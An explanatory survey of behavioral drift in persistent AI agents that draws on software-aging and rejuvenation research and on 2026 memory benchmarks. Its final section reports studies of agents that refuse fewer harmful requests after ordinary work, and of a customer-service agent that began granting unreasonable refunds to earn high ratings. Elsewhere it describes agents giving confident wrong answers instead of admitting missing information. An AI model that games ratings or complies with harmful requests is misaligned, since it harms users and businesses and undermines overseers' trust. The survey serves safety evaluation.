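# Behavioral drift in persistent AI agents: test lengths and reset policies drawn from software aging research

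## Persistent agents, behavioral drift and software aging

A persistent AI agent uses a language model and keeps memory and other state between uses. Examples are a coding assistant with notes on a months-long project and a personal planner with a record of its user's budget, diet and schedule. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to a given text, usually stay fixed between uses. But every conversation adds to or rewrites the stored material that goes into later prompts, so the same request can get a different response in the two-hundredth conversation than in the first. Behavioral drift is a lasting difference of this kind that comes from the accumulated state rather than from a change of task.

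Engineers have long dealt with a related problem in conventional software, called software aging, in which some programs fail more often the longer they run, even though their code has not changed. The usual remedy is rejuvenation, which means stopping the program before it fails and restarting it from a clean internal state. The counterpart for an agent is a reset, which clears, rebuilds or rolls back some or all of the stored state. Aging research has produced ways to estimate how quickly a program degrades and how often to restart it, and the operator of a persistent agent faces much the same questions.

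### What passes from one session to the next

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory system and the control loop that repeatedly calls the model. The agent works in sessions, which are bounded stretches of work or conversation after which the stored state may change. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) divide the memory system into four parts to build AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents' memories keep working over many sessions.

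In the first step, writing, the memory system turns a session's dialogue into a record such as a summary, a list of extracted facts or notes that the agent composes itself. These records persist in the store, typically files or a database. When a new question arrives, retrieval selects part of the store, for instance the latest entries or those most similar to the question, and places it in the prompt. Some systems skip retrieval and insert the whole memory. In the last step, use, the model reasons over the prompt and has to distinguish the entry that answers the question from others that only resemble it.

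Zhu and colleagues put the passage of state from session to session into one equation:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

Here M(t) is the memory at session t, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, U is the write function, and θ stands for the settings of the write function, including its internal model and prompts. M can change even when θ does not. Each update takes the old memory as input, so a detail lost in one session stays lost unless a later dialogue supplies it again. In ordinary use there is a second loop, because H(t) includes the agent's own replies, which depend on M(t).

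Compaction is often the riskiest step in this cycle. It replaces a long history with a shorter summary that fits into the amount of text the model can read at once. Zhu and colleagues call the difficulty a "write-before-query barrier". The system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what later questions will need, and each further rewrite can lose more. Suppose a user tells a planner in March to leave out dairy until a medical test in June. The first summary keeps the whole instruction, but a later one shortens it to "avoids dairy" to save space, and in July the planner is still leaving out cheese. This error occurs even though the model hasn't changed and no component has crashed.

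Operators sometimes replace the model or revise the prompts, which alters θ itself. An agent of any age may then suddenly behave differently, and an observer who does not know about the update could easily mistake this for drift.

### Two meanings of software aging

The term "software aging" has two meanings. Parnas (1994), in *Software Aging*, applied it to programs that lose their value over years. One cause was a failure to keep up with what users want. Parnas's first software product, built in 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The other cause was what Parnas called "ignorant surgery", in which people modify a program without understanding its original design. Their changes contradict that design, the documentation falls behind, and after enough rounds nobody understands the product.

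Parnas also described a third problem, in which a program slows down as it runs because it fails to release memory it has allocated. He wrote that people often confuse this with aging, although it is distinct and easier to cure. The term "software aging" later came to mean this third problem. A year after Parnas's paper, *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) described the planned restart as a remedy for continuously running applications at AT&T. *The fundamentals of software aging*, written by Grottke, Matias and Trivedi for a 2008 conference, dates the notion to thirteen years earlier, and so to the work at AT&T rather than to Parnas. From here on, "software aging" has this run-time meaning, which is the one relevant to agents.

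### From bug to delayed failure

Software aging starts with a mistake in the code, called an aging-related bug. When the program runs the faulty code, nothing visible happens, but the bug leaves behind a small internal error, such as memory that the program never releases, a file that stays locked or a number rounded slightly wrong. *Software Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, also lists corrupted data and fragmented storage. The errors accumulate, and the program slows, hangs or crashes only when they reach some limit.

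The delay hides such bugs from ordinary testing. A server with 8 gigabytes of spare memory that leaks one megabyte per request will run out after about 8,000 requests, so a test of 500 requests will pass every time. The request running when the server crashes is probably not at fault, so a programmer who repeats the last few steps on a restarted server sees them succeed. A long enough test will expose a leak that occurs at every request, but it may still miss one that needs a rare combination of circumstances.

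Langner and Andrzejak (2013) cite an estimate, based on bug reports from large open-source projects, that software aging causes about 1% of discovered malfunctions. The estimate leaves out malfunctions that nobody discovered. They also note that the causes of aging are hard to isolate even after someone has noticed the symptoms, and that teams usually work around the problem with scheduled restarts.

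However, a successful restart is only weak evidence of aging. Many failures depend on the timing of events inside the machine and disappear on a second attempt, no matter how long the program has been running. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan cite a study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers in which 70% of failures were transient failures caused by timing problems. To attribute a failure to aging, one has to show that it becomes more likely the longer the program runs.

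### The Patriot battery and the billing system

The best-documented and deadliest case of software aging occurred on February 25, 1991, when a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count into a real number to predict where the target would appear next. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost some precision, and the loss grew in proportion to the count. The calculated time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour of running and by about a third of a second after 100 hours. At a Scud's speed, the 100-hour error shifted the "range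 gate", the area of sky in which the radar looks for the missile, by 687 meters.

According to Patriot officials, the system would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift after eight hours, and the US Army had their data two weeks before the attack. The error was proportional to running time, so the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

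Nobody had done that calculation for the crews. The designers had meant the Patriot to move around and operate for only a few hours at each site, and Army officials assumed that other users did not run it for eight hours or more at a time. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared these would shut the system down. On February 21 the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but the message did not specify how long that was, according to GAO. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

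A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, conclude that restarting the computer after every eight hours of running could have prevented the failure. The Israeli figures support this, since the shift would never have gone beyond 20%. The crews only needed to know how long they could run the system between restarts, which the Army could have worked out, without the crews understanding the bug, from one good recording of a system in long use.

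AT&T used restarts as routine maintenance. Trivedi and colleagues recount that its billing applications tended to crash or hang after running for some time. Huang and colleagues periodically restarted such server programs when they were most idle, to minimize disruption. For long computations, they returned the program to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, to preserve the work done up to that point. They also derived the conditions under which restarting is worthwhile, since every restart causes downtime.

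### Hazard rate and the Weibull curve

Whether a restart helps depends on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time or use given no failure so far. A restart lowers a hazard rate that has risen with age, but it achieves nothing if the rate is constant, because a freshly started program is then as likely to fail as an old one. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* (Bao, Sun and Trivedi, 2005) proves that, in its model of a leaking program, the failure rate settles to a constant when there are no leaks and increases as leaks accumulate.

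A common way to describe all the cases with one formula is the Weibull survival curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where S(t) is the probability of reaching age t without a failure. The scale s sets how long failures take to arrive: by age s about 63% of systems have failed, whatever the value of k. The shape k gives the direction. The hazard rate is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), which rises with age if k is above 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and falls if k is below 1.

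The table compares three imaginary agents, all with s = 100 sessions. The last column assumes that the agent is reset after every tenth session and that each reset makes it as good as new.

| Shape k | Hazard per session at age 10 | Hazard per session at age 200 | No failure in 10 sessions | No failure in 200 sessions | No failure in 200 sessions, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.35% | 73% | 24% | 0.2% |
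| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 99% | 2% | 82% |

In a ten-session test, the agent with k = 2 looks by far the safest of the three, but over 200 sessions it is the worst. Resets make it much safer, but they make the agent with k = 0.5 much less safe, because they keep returning that agent to the early period in which it fails most. The Weibull hazard, which Trivedi and colleagues use in their worked examples, is a convenient curve that not every system follows. It would poorly fit the leaking server described above, which runs without trouble for 8,000 requests and then stops.

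An agent's age t is best counted in sessions since the last reset, because an agent that nobody consults for a month writes nothing new to its memory. Trivedi and colleagues observe that software is likewise unlikely to age while idle, so processing time is a more realistic measure than calendar time. The Apache web server applies this principle by replacing its processes after a certain number of requests.

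### Where the comparison is weak

A restarted program loses little of value because the customer records and bills normally sit in a database that the restart does not touch. Restarts do interrupt work, however. The Patriot could not detect targets for about a minute, and Trivedi and colleagues count any queued transactions as lost in their models. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) deliberately separated the recovery of a running process from the recovery of its data so that they could restart small parts of a system with little disruption.

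An agent's memory is much harder to divide in this way because the same notes contain both what it has learned and its errors. The entry "Avoids dairy" was useful in April but wrong by July. A full reset removes that error along with everything else the planner has recorded about its user, who then has to explain it all again. If those records were making the agent more reliable, its hazard rate was falling with age, and it belongs in the first row of the table.

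The assumption behind the table's last column, that a restarted program is as good as new, is also weaker for agents. Models of software rejuvenation commonly make this assumption, and it is reasonable when the restart wipes the working memory. But an agent that returns to a saved copy of its notes gets back any errors the copy contained. Decline is also harder to measure in agents. An operator can watch a server's free memory shrink, but Zhu and colleagues observe that an agent may go on answering fluently after the exact value that mattered has disappeared from its store.

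Some problems with an agent's memory are closer to aging in Parnas's sense. The planner's note went out of date because its user's circumstances changed, much as the 1960 program did even though nobody modified it. A summarizer that keeps rewriting notes without the conversations they came from does something like what Parnas called ignorant surgery. His preventive measures for old software were careful design, documentation and review, and did not include restarting. A reset can delete the planner's stale note, but somebody still has to tell the planner that the user eats cheese again.

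## How growing memory makes an agent's answers go wrong

To find out whether an agent's memory gets worse with use, a tester needs a long history and the right answer to every question about it. Logs from real users rarely come with such answers, so Zhu and colleagues generate the histories for AgingBench. The current version, from November 2026, has six scenarios, including a lifestyle planner and a developer's assistant for a changing codebase. It tests ten memory systems with six models from the GPT and Claude families. The first version, from May, used other scenarios and models, and its figures do not apply to the current one.

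### Histories with an answer key

Each history, or timeline, is a series of dated sessions. Zhu and colleagues adapt ordinary conversations from an older memory benchmark and insert short exchanges containing the facts they will later ask about. In one timeline, the user wants to book a study room and mentions their library membership number, 46912. In later sessions, the user also mentions an uncle's library number and a cousin's. Every planted fact comes with twelve similar facts about other people, and with six exchanges on the same topic that don't give a value.

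The main experiments run for 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (words and word fragments). All the planted facts appear in the first eight sessions. At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, Zhu and colleagues freeze the memory and ask about the same eight facts, so a decline cannot come from harder questions. They also ask about values that change during the timeline and compare them with similar values that never change. A second set of timelines runs for 200 sessions. Most questions require a name or a number, so a program can mark the answers against the key without a second language model as judge.

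A strong model, gpt-6-sol, answered 99.0% of the questions correctly when it read the entire histories. The histories contain the information needed, so an agent's failures usually come from how it stored, found or used that information.

### Compression, interference, revision and maintenance

Compression errors arise when the memory system drops a detail while writing or rewriting its record. In session 4 of one timeline, the user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence and never brings it up again. One memory system, Summarize, rewrites its whole memory after every session as a single summary with a word limit. By session 30, new material had pushed the line about the brand from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. Over the next five sessions, the summaries ran over the limit, the harness cut off the ends, and VelvetEssence disappeared. *Lost in Context Compaction*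 (2026) describes the same kind of loss within one session. In one example, a summary keeps the user's request to delete promotional and spam emails but leaves out a condition the user had set on the task.

Interference occurs when a fact is still stored but similar entries keep the agent from using it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user has a budget app called PennyTrack, which works with a bank called ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentions that Alex has an app called CoinWatch and adds, "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank." When Zhu and colleagues asked at session 50 which bank the user's own app works with, the agent answered StarlingBank. A simple search of the stored conversations had returned both banks but missed the lines connecting CoinWatch to Alex.

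Revision errors involve values that change. One user moves to a new coworking space 40 times in 200 sessions. The user's current space is ZenCubicle at session 8 and OrbitHaven at session 200, and an agent that gives any earlier name is out of date. Such errors can be dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, published with the first version, a user with a shellfish allergy says that squid and octopus are now off limits too, but five sessions later the agent approves an order of calamari.

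Maintenance errors appear after the operator changes the agent. In another illustration, the operator deletes the old transcripts and leaves only the compacted memory. Before the deletion, the agent can name a shop's best-selling product and the 4,892 units sold. Afterwards, it recalls only that several fitness products did well. The current experiments replace the memory-writing model at session 30 and compare the result with a run that keeps the original model. The replacement can do considerable harm to a memory that the model keeps rewriting, but it hardly affects stores that keep everything.

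### Keeping everything or rewriting it

The table gives the losses for the first three mechanisms. In each cell the first number is for gpt-4o-mini and the second for gpt-6-luna, a much newer model. The model that answers the questions also writes the memory in systems that use a model for that. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Facts missing at session 50 (%) | Accuracy lost since session 8 on facts still stored (points) | Changed values answered with an outdated one at session 50 (%) |
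|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Every exchange, word for word | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Every exchange, plus a graph of the names in it | 0 / 0 | 30 / 27 | 70 / 59 |
| A-Mem | A note for every turn, with links | 0 / 0 | 48 / 36 | 72 / 74 |
| MemoryOS | Exchanges, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 / 0 | 35 / 22 | 87 / 85 |
| LightMem | Facts extracted from shortened turns | 22 / 1 | 31 / 23 | 65 / 52 |
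| SimpleMem | Short extracted statements | 8 / 0 | 29 / 11 | 43 / 9 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts that the model can update or delete | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 |
| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits after each session | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after each session | 88 / 56 | 15 / 21 | 56 / 13 |
| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of the rest | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 |

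Only the interference column measures a change with age. A fact the system never recorded counts as missing at session 50, and the figures for outdated values have no session-8 baseline. High numbers in those two columns show that a memory is poor at session 50, but it may have been poor from the start.

The four systems at the top of the table lost no facts but gave outdated values for 54% to 87% of the attributes that had changed. By session 50, such a store holds 24 similarly worded versions of the user's coworking space, and the current one often does not reach the model. Summarize and Consolidating rewrite their stored memory, which can replace an old value with the new one but also drops facts that the user has not mentioned lately. With gpt-6-luna, Consolidating gave an outdated value for only 4% of the changed attributes, but it had lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

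The word limit explains part of that loss. Zhu and colleagues set it at 2% of the history's length, which leaves fewer than 2,000 words for 50 sessions, and a looser limit would presumably reduce the loss. The results also varied widely between timelines. Summarize's 21-point interference loss with gpt-6-luna has a standard deviation of 25 points across 18 timelines. Consolidating's 17-point figure is based on about four facts, because nearly all of the 144 facts in the test had already been lost.

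Zhu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that no memory system is best on every mechanism, but the notebook comes close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it lost 1% of the facts, its interference loss was 3 points, and it gave outdated values for 4% of the changed attributes. No other system beat it by more than a point on any of these measures. The notebook's instructions set no limit on its total length, so old facts did not have to be removed to make room for new ones. Over a much longer history, it would either grow very large or need a limit.

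### What a stronger model can repair

Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model reduces errors only in the steps it performs itself. When they put the whole history in the prompt, accuracy on the planted facts at session 50 was 8% with gpt-4o-mini and 94% with gpt-6-luna. With Naive RAG, it rose only from 58% to 62%, because the search index chooses what the model reads, and a better model cannot use a passage the index doesn't retrieve. With the notebook, which the model both writes and reads, accuracy rose from 19% to 87%.

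Using a stronger model for a stage does not necessarily fix it, though. The model writes the summaries in Consolidating too, and accuracy there was 7% with gpt-4o-mini and 2% with gpt-6-luna.

The models in AgingBench are mostly small, which leaves open whether larger models would rewrite their memories safely. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested some larger models on a different kind of memory, in which an agent writes down general lessons from its past tasks. The clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI problems, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it update its lessons after each problem, with the correct solutions in view. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same problems. When it wrote its lessons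 from all 19 problems at once, it still solved every one. The solutions were the same in both cases, so updating the lessons after each problem caused the drop.

Editing old notes was especially harmful. In another test with GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues measured 43% accuracy when the model could rewrite existing notes and 64% when it could only add and delete them. Keeping the raw records of past attempts, without any lessons, gave 77%. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such lasting damage with a mistake in searching a fixed store, which affects only one answer. The paper's argument is conceptual, and the experiments with GPT-5.4 fit it well.

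Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own memories over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of many measurements is partly luck, so even a stable agent's score would probably fall somewhat after its peak. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by luck. Claude Sonnet 5, however, was still doing better at step 400 with its memory than without one.

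Some agents also tolerate summaries well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), two models that can read a million tokens at once did about equally well on long tasks whether the harness compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Saving the full text to a file before each compaction did not consistently improve results. Compaction may have done so little harm in these tasks because an agent in the middle of a coding task can usually reread the files it needs. A planner cannot look up a preference that its user mentioned once and its summary left out.

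### Answers that no entry contains

Some questions have no single entry as their answer. To say which coworking space the user has now, an agent needs only the latest mention. To say how many the user has tried, it has to find every mention and count. Zhu and colleagues call such values derived state. They tested them on 200-session timelines, varying the number of times a value changed, with gpt-6-luna as the model:

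| Versions of the value | Naive RAG, current value | Whole history in the prompt, current value | Whole history in the prompt, number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 6% |

Naive RAG starts to get the current value wrong once a value has more versions than one search returns. When the whole history is in the prompt, the model still finds the current value most of the time, but its counts become almost always wrong, so better retrieval would not be enough. A running budget poses the same problem, because after 30 purchases the remaining balance may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

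The test was strict in that the model ran at low reasoning effort and had to reply with only the number. An agent that could list the mentions or run a short program might count much better. Zhu and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of keeping such values in a structured record and updating it at each change. With a counter that goes up by one whenever the user moves, the agent could answer the question without searching the history.

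### Wrong answers from the right evidence

Agents also make mistakes when the correct entry is in the prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from retrieval by giving models exactly four numbered statements per question, with the instruction that later statements replace earlier ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, accuracy dropped to 44.6% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated value.

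The outdated values in this test often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented. In one case the older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues note that the models may have answered from what they learned in training. That would not happen with the name of a user's gym.

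Users often do not announce a change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of someone who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The two statements do not contradict each other, but a good assistant would stop planning bicycle commutes. The researchers wrote 400 such cases and tested each with three kinds of request: a direct question about whether the old information still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on it. The best existing system they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Where the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, such as the city the user lives in, it scored 92% on direct questions, 30% on requests with a false assumption and 71% on ordinary requests.

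Failed retrieval explains only some of the wrong answers. LightMem, one of the systems in the AgingBench table, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the agent still got 56% of those wrong. When the request contained a false assumption, the agent failed 99% of the time despite having the new information. Chao and colleagues traced much of the problem to the step where LightMem saves new information. LightMem often found the old entry that the new information affected, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old and new versions then both stayed in memory.

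A prototype that marks old entries as outdated when new information arrives raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped much less with ordinary requests, where the score was 32% when the change concerned the same attribute and 43% when it indirectly affected another attribute.

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, classify memory errors by the model's answer as commission, omission, distortion or confabulation. In an omission, the model admits that it could not find the information. In a confabulation, it gives a wrong answer even though the right one is in its prompt. Better retrieval can reduce omissions but not confabulations. Three annotators labeled answers to 500 questions and agreed closely. However, the model, Qwen3-32B, got only 24.9% of the questions right. The benchmark also asks each question only once, at the end of a history,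 so the results don't show which errors become more common as an agent ages.

It still helps in reading AgingBench, because the same mechanism can produce both honest and misleading answers. When a summary loses a fact, one model may respond "I don't know" and another may give a competing answer instead.

### Failures that look like ordinary answers

With Naive RAG and gpt-4o-mini, accuracy on the planted facts fell by 37 points between sessions 8 and 50, although every fact was still in the store. Zhu and colleagues observed that the model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. They add that asking for the bare value discouraged the model from admitting that it did not know. An agent in normal use might admit this more often.

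An operator who watches only for "I don't know" will notice some memory failures and miss others, as the case of the skincare brand shows. After gpt-6-luna's summary had lost VelvetEssence, the agent mostly replied that it did not have the information, although it named another brand at session 45. With gpt-4o-mini and the notebook, the errors began earlier. The model had recorded VelvetEssence as a store, so by session 12 the only note containing the word "cosmetics" was about a neighbor's favorite brand, and the agent gave that one. After session 24 the model deleted 86 notes in one update, including the note on VelvetEssence, and by session 50 the agent was naming the favorite brand of the user's college roommate.

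Direct questions also make an agent look more reliable than it is. When a user asks "Who is my current nutritionist?", the agent knows what to look for. In practice, a user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist about adding allergen-free snacks to next month's meal plan. The agent then has to work out that it needs a name, and a search for meal plans and snacks will return many other entries. When Zhu and colleagues turned their questions into such requests, accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. Most of the failed replies looked like finished drafts, but the name was missing, replaced by a placeholder or wrong. Only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

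Other papers from 2026 also found that agents do not always act on the information they have. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved text containing the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on that value in 30 of them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognize a user's newer preference but still let the old one influence their answer.

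A successful task can also hide a fault. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for a file, discovers that the directory has moved, finishes the task and leaves the old path in its memory. A scorer would count that session as a success, but the outdated path would still be there for the next one. A test of a persistent agent therefore has to both include tasks that depend on remembered values and check the memory as well as the result.

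### Short histories and invented users

The decline in AgingBench is a poor guide to how many sessions a real agent will last. Zhu and colleagues packed all the rival facts and more than half the updates of a 200-session timeline into each 50-session timeline, so the user changes coworking space about every other session. This speeds up the test, but few users change their minds so often. An agent whose user rarely changes anything might take far longer to show the same losses.

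The timelines also leave out the feedback an agent gets in real use. Their conversations are written in advance, and the agent's answers at the checkpoints do not go into its memory. A wrong answer therefore never becomes a stored "fact" that misleads the agent later, and no user ever corrects it. In deployment, stored errors would make aging worse and user corrections would slow it down, but AgingBench cannot show which effect is stronger.

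The sessions are short too, at roughly 2,400 tokens each. A whole 50-session timeline would fit below the lowest compaction threshold in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, which tested models on single long tasks. With the entire history in its prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, with no decline since session 8. An operator with a good model could keep a history of this length in the prompt, though the model would have to process it again for every request. Memory systems become hard to avoid when the history no longer fits in the model's context window. Even the 200-session timelines, at 444,000 tokens, fit in a million-token window.

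## How long operation changes what an agent does

The memory failures described so far mostly lead to wrong answers. Memory can also change how an agent behaves even when every entry is correct, for example by making the agent less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Researchers measure such changes by giving an agent the same kind of test requests before and after a period of ordinary work.

### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

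Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past attempts and reads them before new ones. It ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds fixing bugs in open-source software. The researchers gave it requests for malicious code from a safety benchmark before and after those rounds. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases afterwards, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

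The model's weights had not changed, so the difference came from the strategies in the prompt. This comparison does not show whether the content of the strategies mattered or only the length they added to the prompt.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful requests from separate test sets. In one experiment, when the agents used a fixed memory of workflows from earlier tasks, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three safety tests. Some of the rises were small, so the agreement across models is more convincing than any single figure. For example, on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for agents that use a web browser, attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose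 from 17% to 23%.

Another experiment used ReasoningBank, a memory system that adds short written lessons after each task. To control for length, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. Each table cell gives attack success (%) before the agent had any lessons, with lessons, and with longer instructions instead of lessons.

| Model | BrowserART | Household tasks |
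|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 / 51 / 38 | 21.2 / 27.9 / 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 / 22 / 17 | 30.1 / 36.8 / 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 / 64 / 49 | 24.5 / 32.3 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 / 51 / 41 | 25.3 / 27.9 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 / 79 / 68 | 15.6 / 24.5 / 16.0 |

The lessons raised attack success by 2.6 to 16 points, while longer instructions, the control, changed it by at most 3.3 points in either direction. GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions, and the clarifications and constraints it included may have made the agents a little more careful. Irrelevant text of the same length would have been a cleaner control.

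Most of the lessons describe how to get a task done. One tells the household agent to locate an object before trying to use it. This helps with tasks like switching on a lamp, but it also encourages the agent to start planning when it should refuse. Three annotators examined the cases in which lessons had made a safe agent unsafe, and they attributed most of them to advice of this kind. In the other cases, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't write its plans in the required format, and the lessons taught it how. Formatting explained 39% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

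Agents that read seven or nine lessons from their memory before each household task behaved less safely than agents that read one or three, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

Both teams tried simple remedies. When Zhao and colleagues added lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had refused, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. The refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

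### Sudden changes and early rises

Testers need to know when an agent changed, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. A long test with regular checks will reveal a gradual decline in safety, but if safety drops suddenly, an agent can pass every check and become unsafe soon after the last one.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their safety tests as the agents learned, every 20 steps on household tasks and every 10 on web tasks. Attack success rose sharply near the start and then leveled off, and no model returned to its original level. For agents like these, a fairly short test would catch most of the change, and a longer one would mainly confirm that it lasts.

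Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent, using Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or about 20 more failures on a test of 657 cases, in a single run. They describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but it is better evidence that the agent did not recover than that it kept getting worse.

Shao and colleagues saw a different pattern in a customer-service agent that ran on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds. They tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

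With only ten test requests, each changed answer moves the score by ten points, so even a gradual decline would show up as jumps. The refund in the logs makes it more likely that the jump was real. Round 60 itself isn't significant, because in another run the same sort of customer might turn up in round 5 or never. A 50-round test of this agent would have shown nothing wrong, and a 100-round test of a similar agent with more reasonable customers might also show nothing.

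Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand to test whether other models would learn the same bad habits. The histories were set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and each included a shortcut that had earned good feedback but would now harm the user or the business. The seven models never behaved unsafely without the histories. With them, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the agent, so operators can't use this figure to estimate how often ordinary use would produce such a history.

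A tester could plant such an event early, though this is a proposal and not an established method. For example, the tester could have a simulated customer demand an undeserved refund in session 5, give the agent a top rating if it pays, and then check how it treats the next few customers. This would show whether the agent is vulnerable without waiting for such a customer to appear by chance. The tester would still need a long run with realistic customers to estimate how often the problem arises.

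### Personal preferences in professional tasks

An agent can also carry a preference from one part of a user's life into another. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the agent later has to merge a large product catalog for the user's employer, it sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The memory is accurate and the agent has picked the right tool, but it has chosen a worse setting, which the user may never see.

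The researchers built a benchmark of 105 such tasks in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. They ran each task without memory, with neutral memories and with biased memories. The biased ones described personal habits such as impatience or extreme thrift, and the neutral ones were everyday details of similar length. For each kind of memory, a program calculated

r = (critical settings that changed for the worse) / (all critical settings),

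using the agent's choices without memory as the reference. If a tool has four critical settings and the agent makes two of them worse, r is 0.5. The measure of drift is the value of r with biased memories minus its value with neutral ones, which removes the effect of simply having a memory.

Across eight models, r was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. These are worst-case figures because a language model rewrote each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the memories often used the same words as the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. Much, but not all, of GPT-5.4's drift therefore depended on the shared words.

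Memory systems can make the problem worse. The researchers introduced the same preferences through conversations and let three systems, including Mem0 and SimpleMem from the AgingBench table, decide what to store. The systems often stored a preference as a general rule without its personal context, so an agent that reads "prefers quick checks" can't tell that the remark was about novels.

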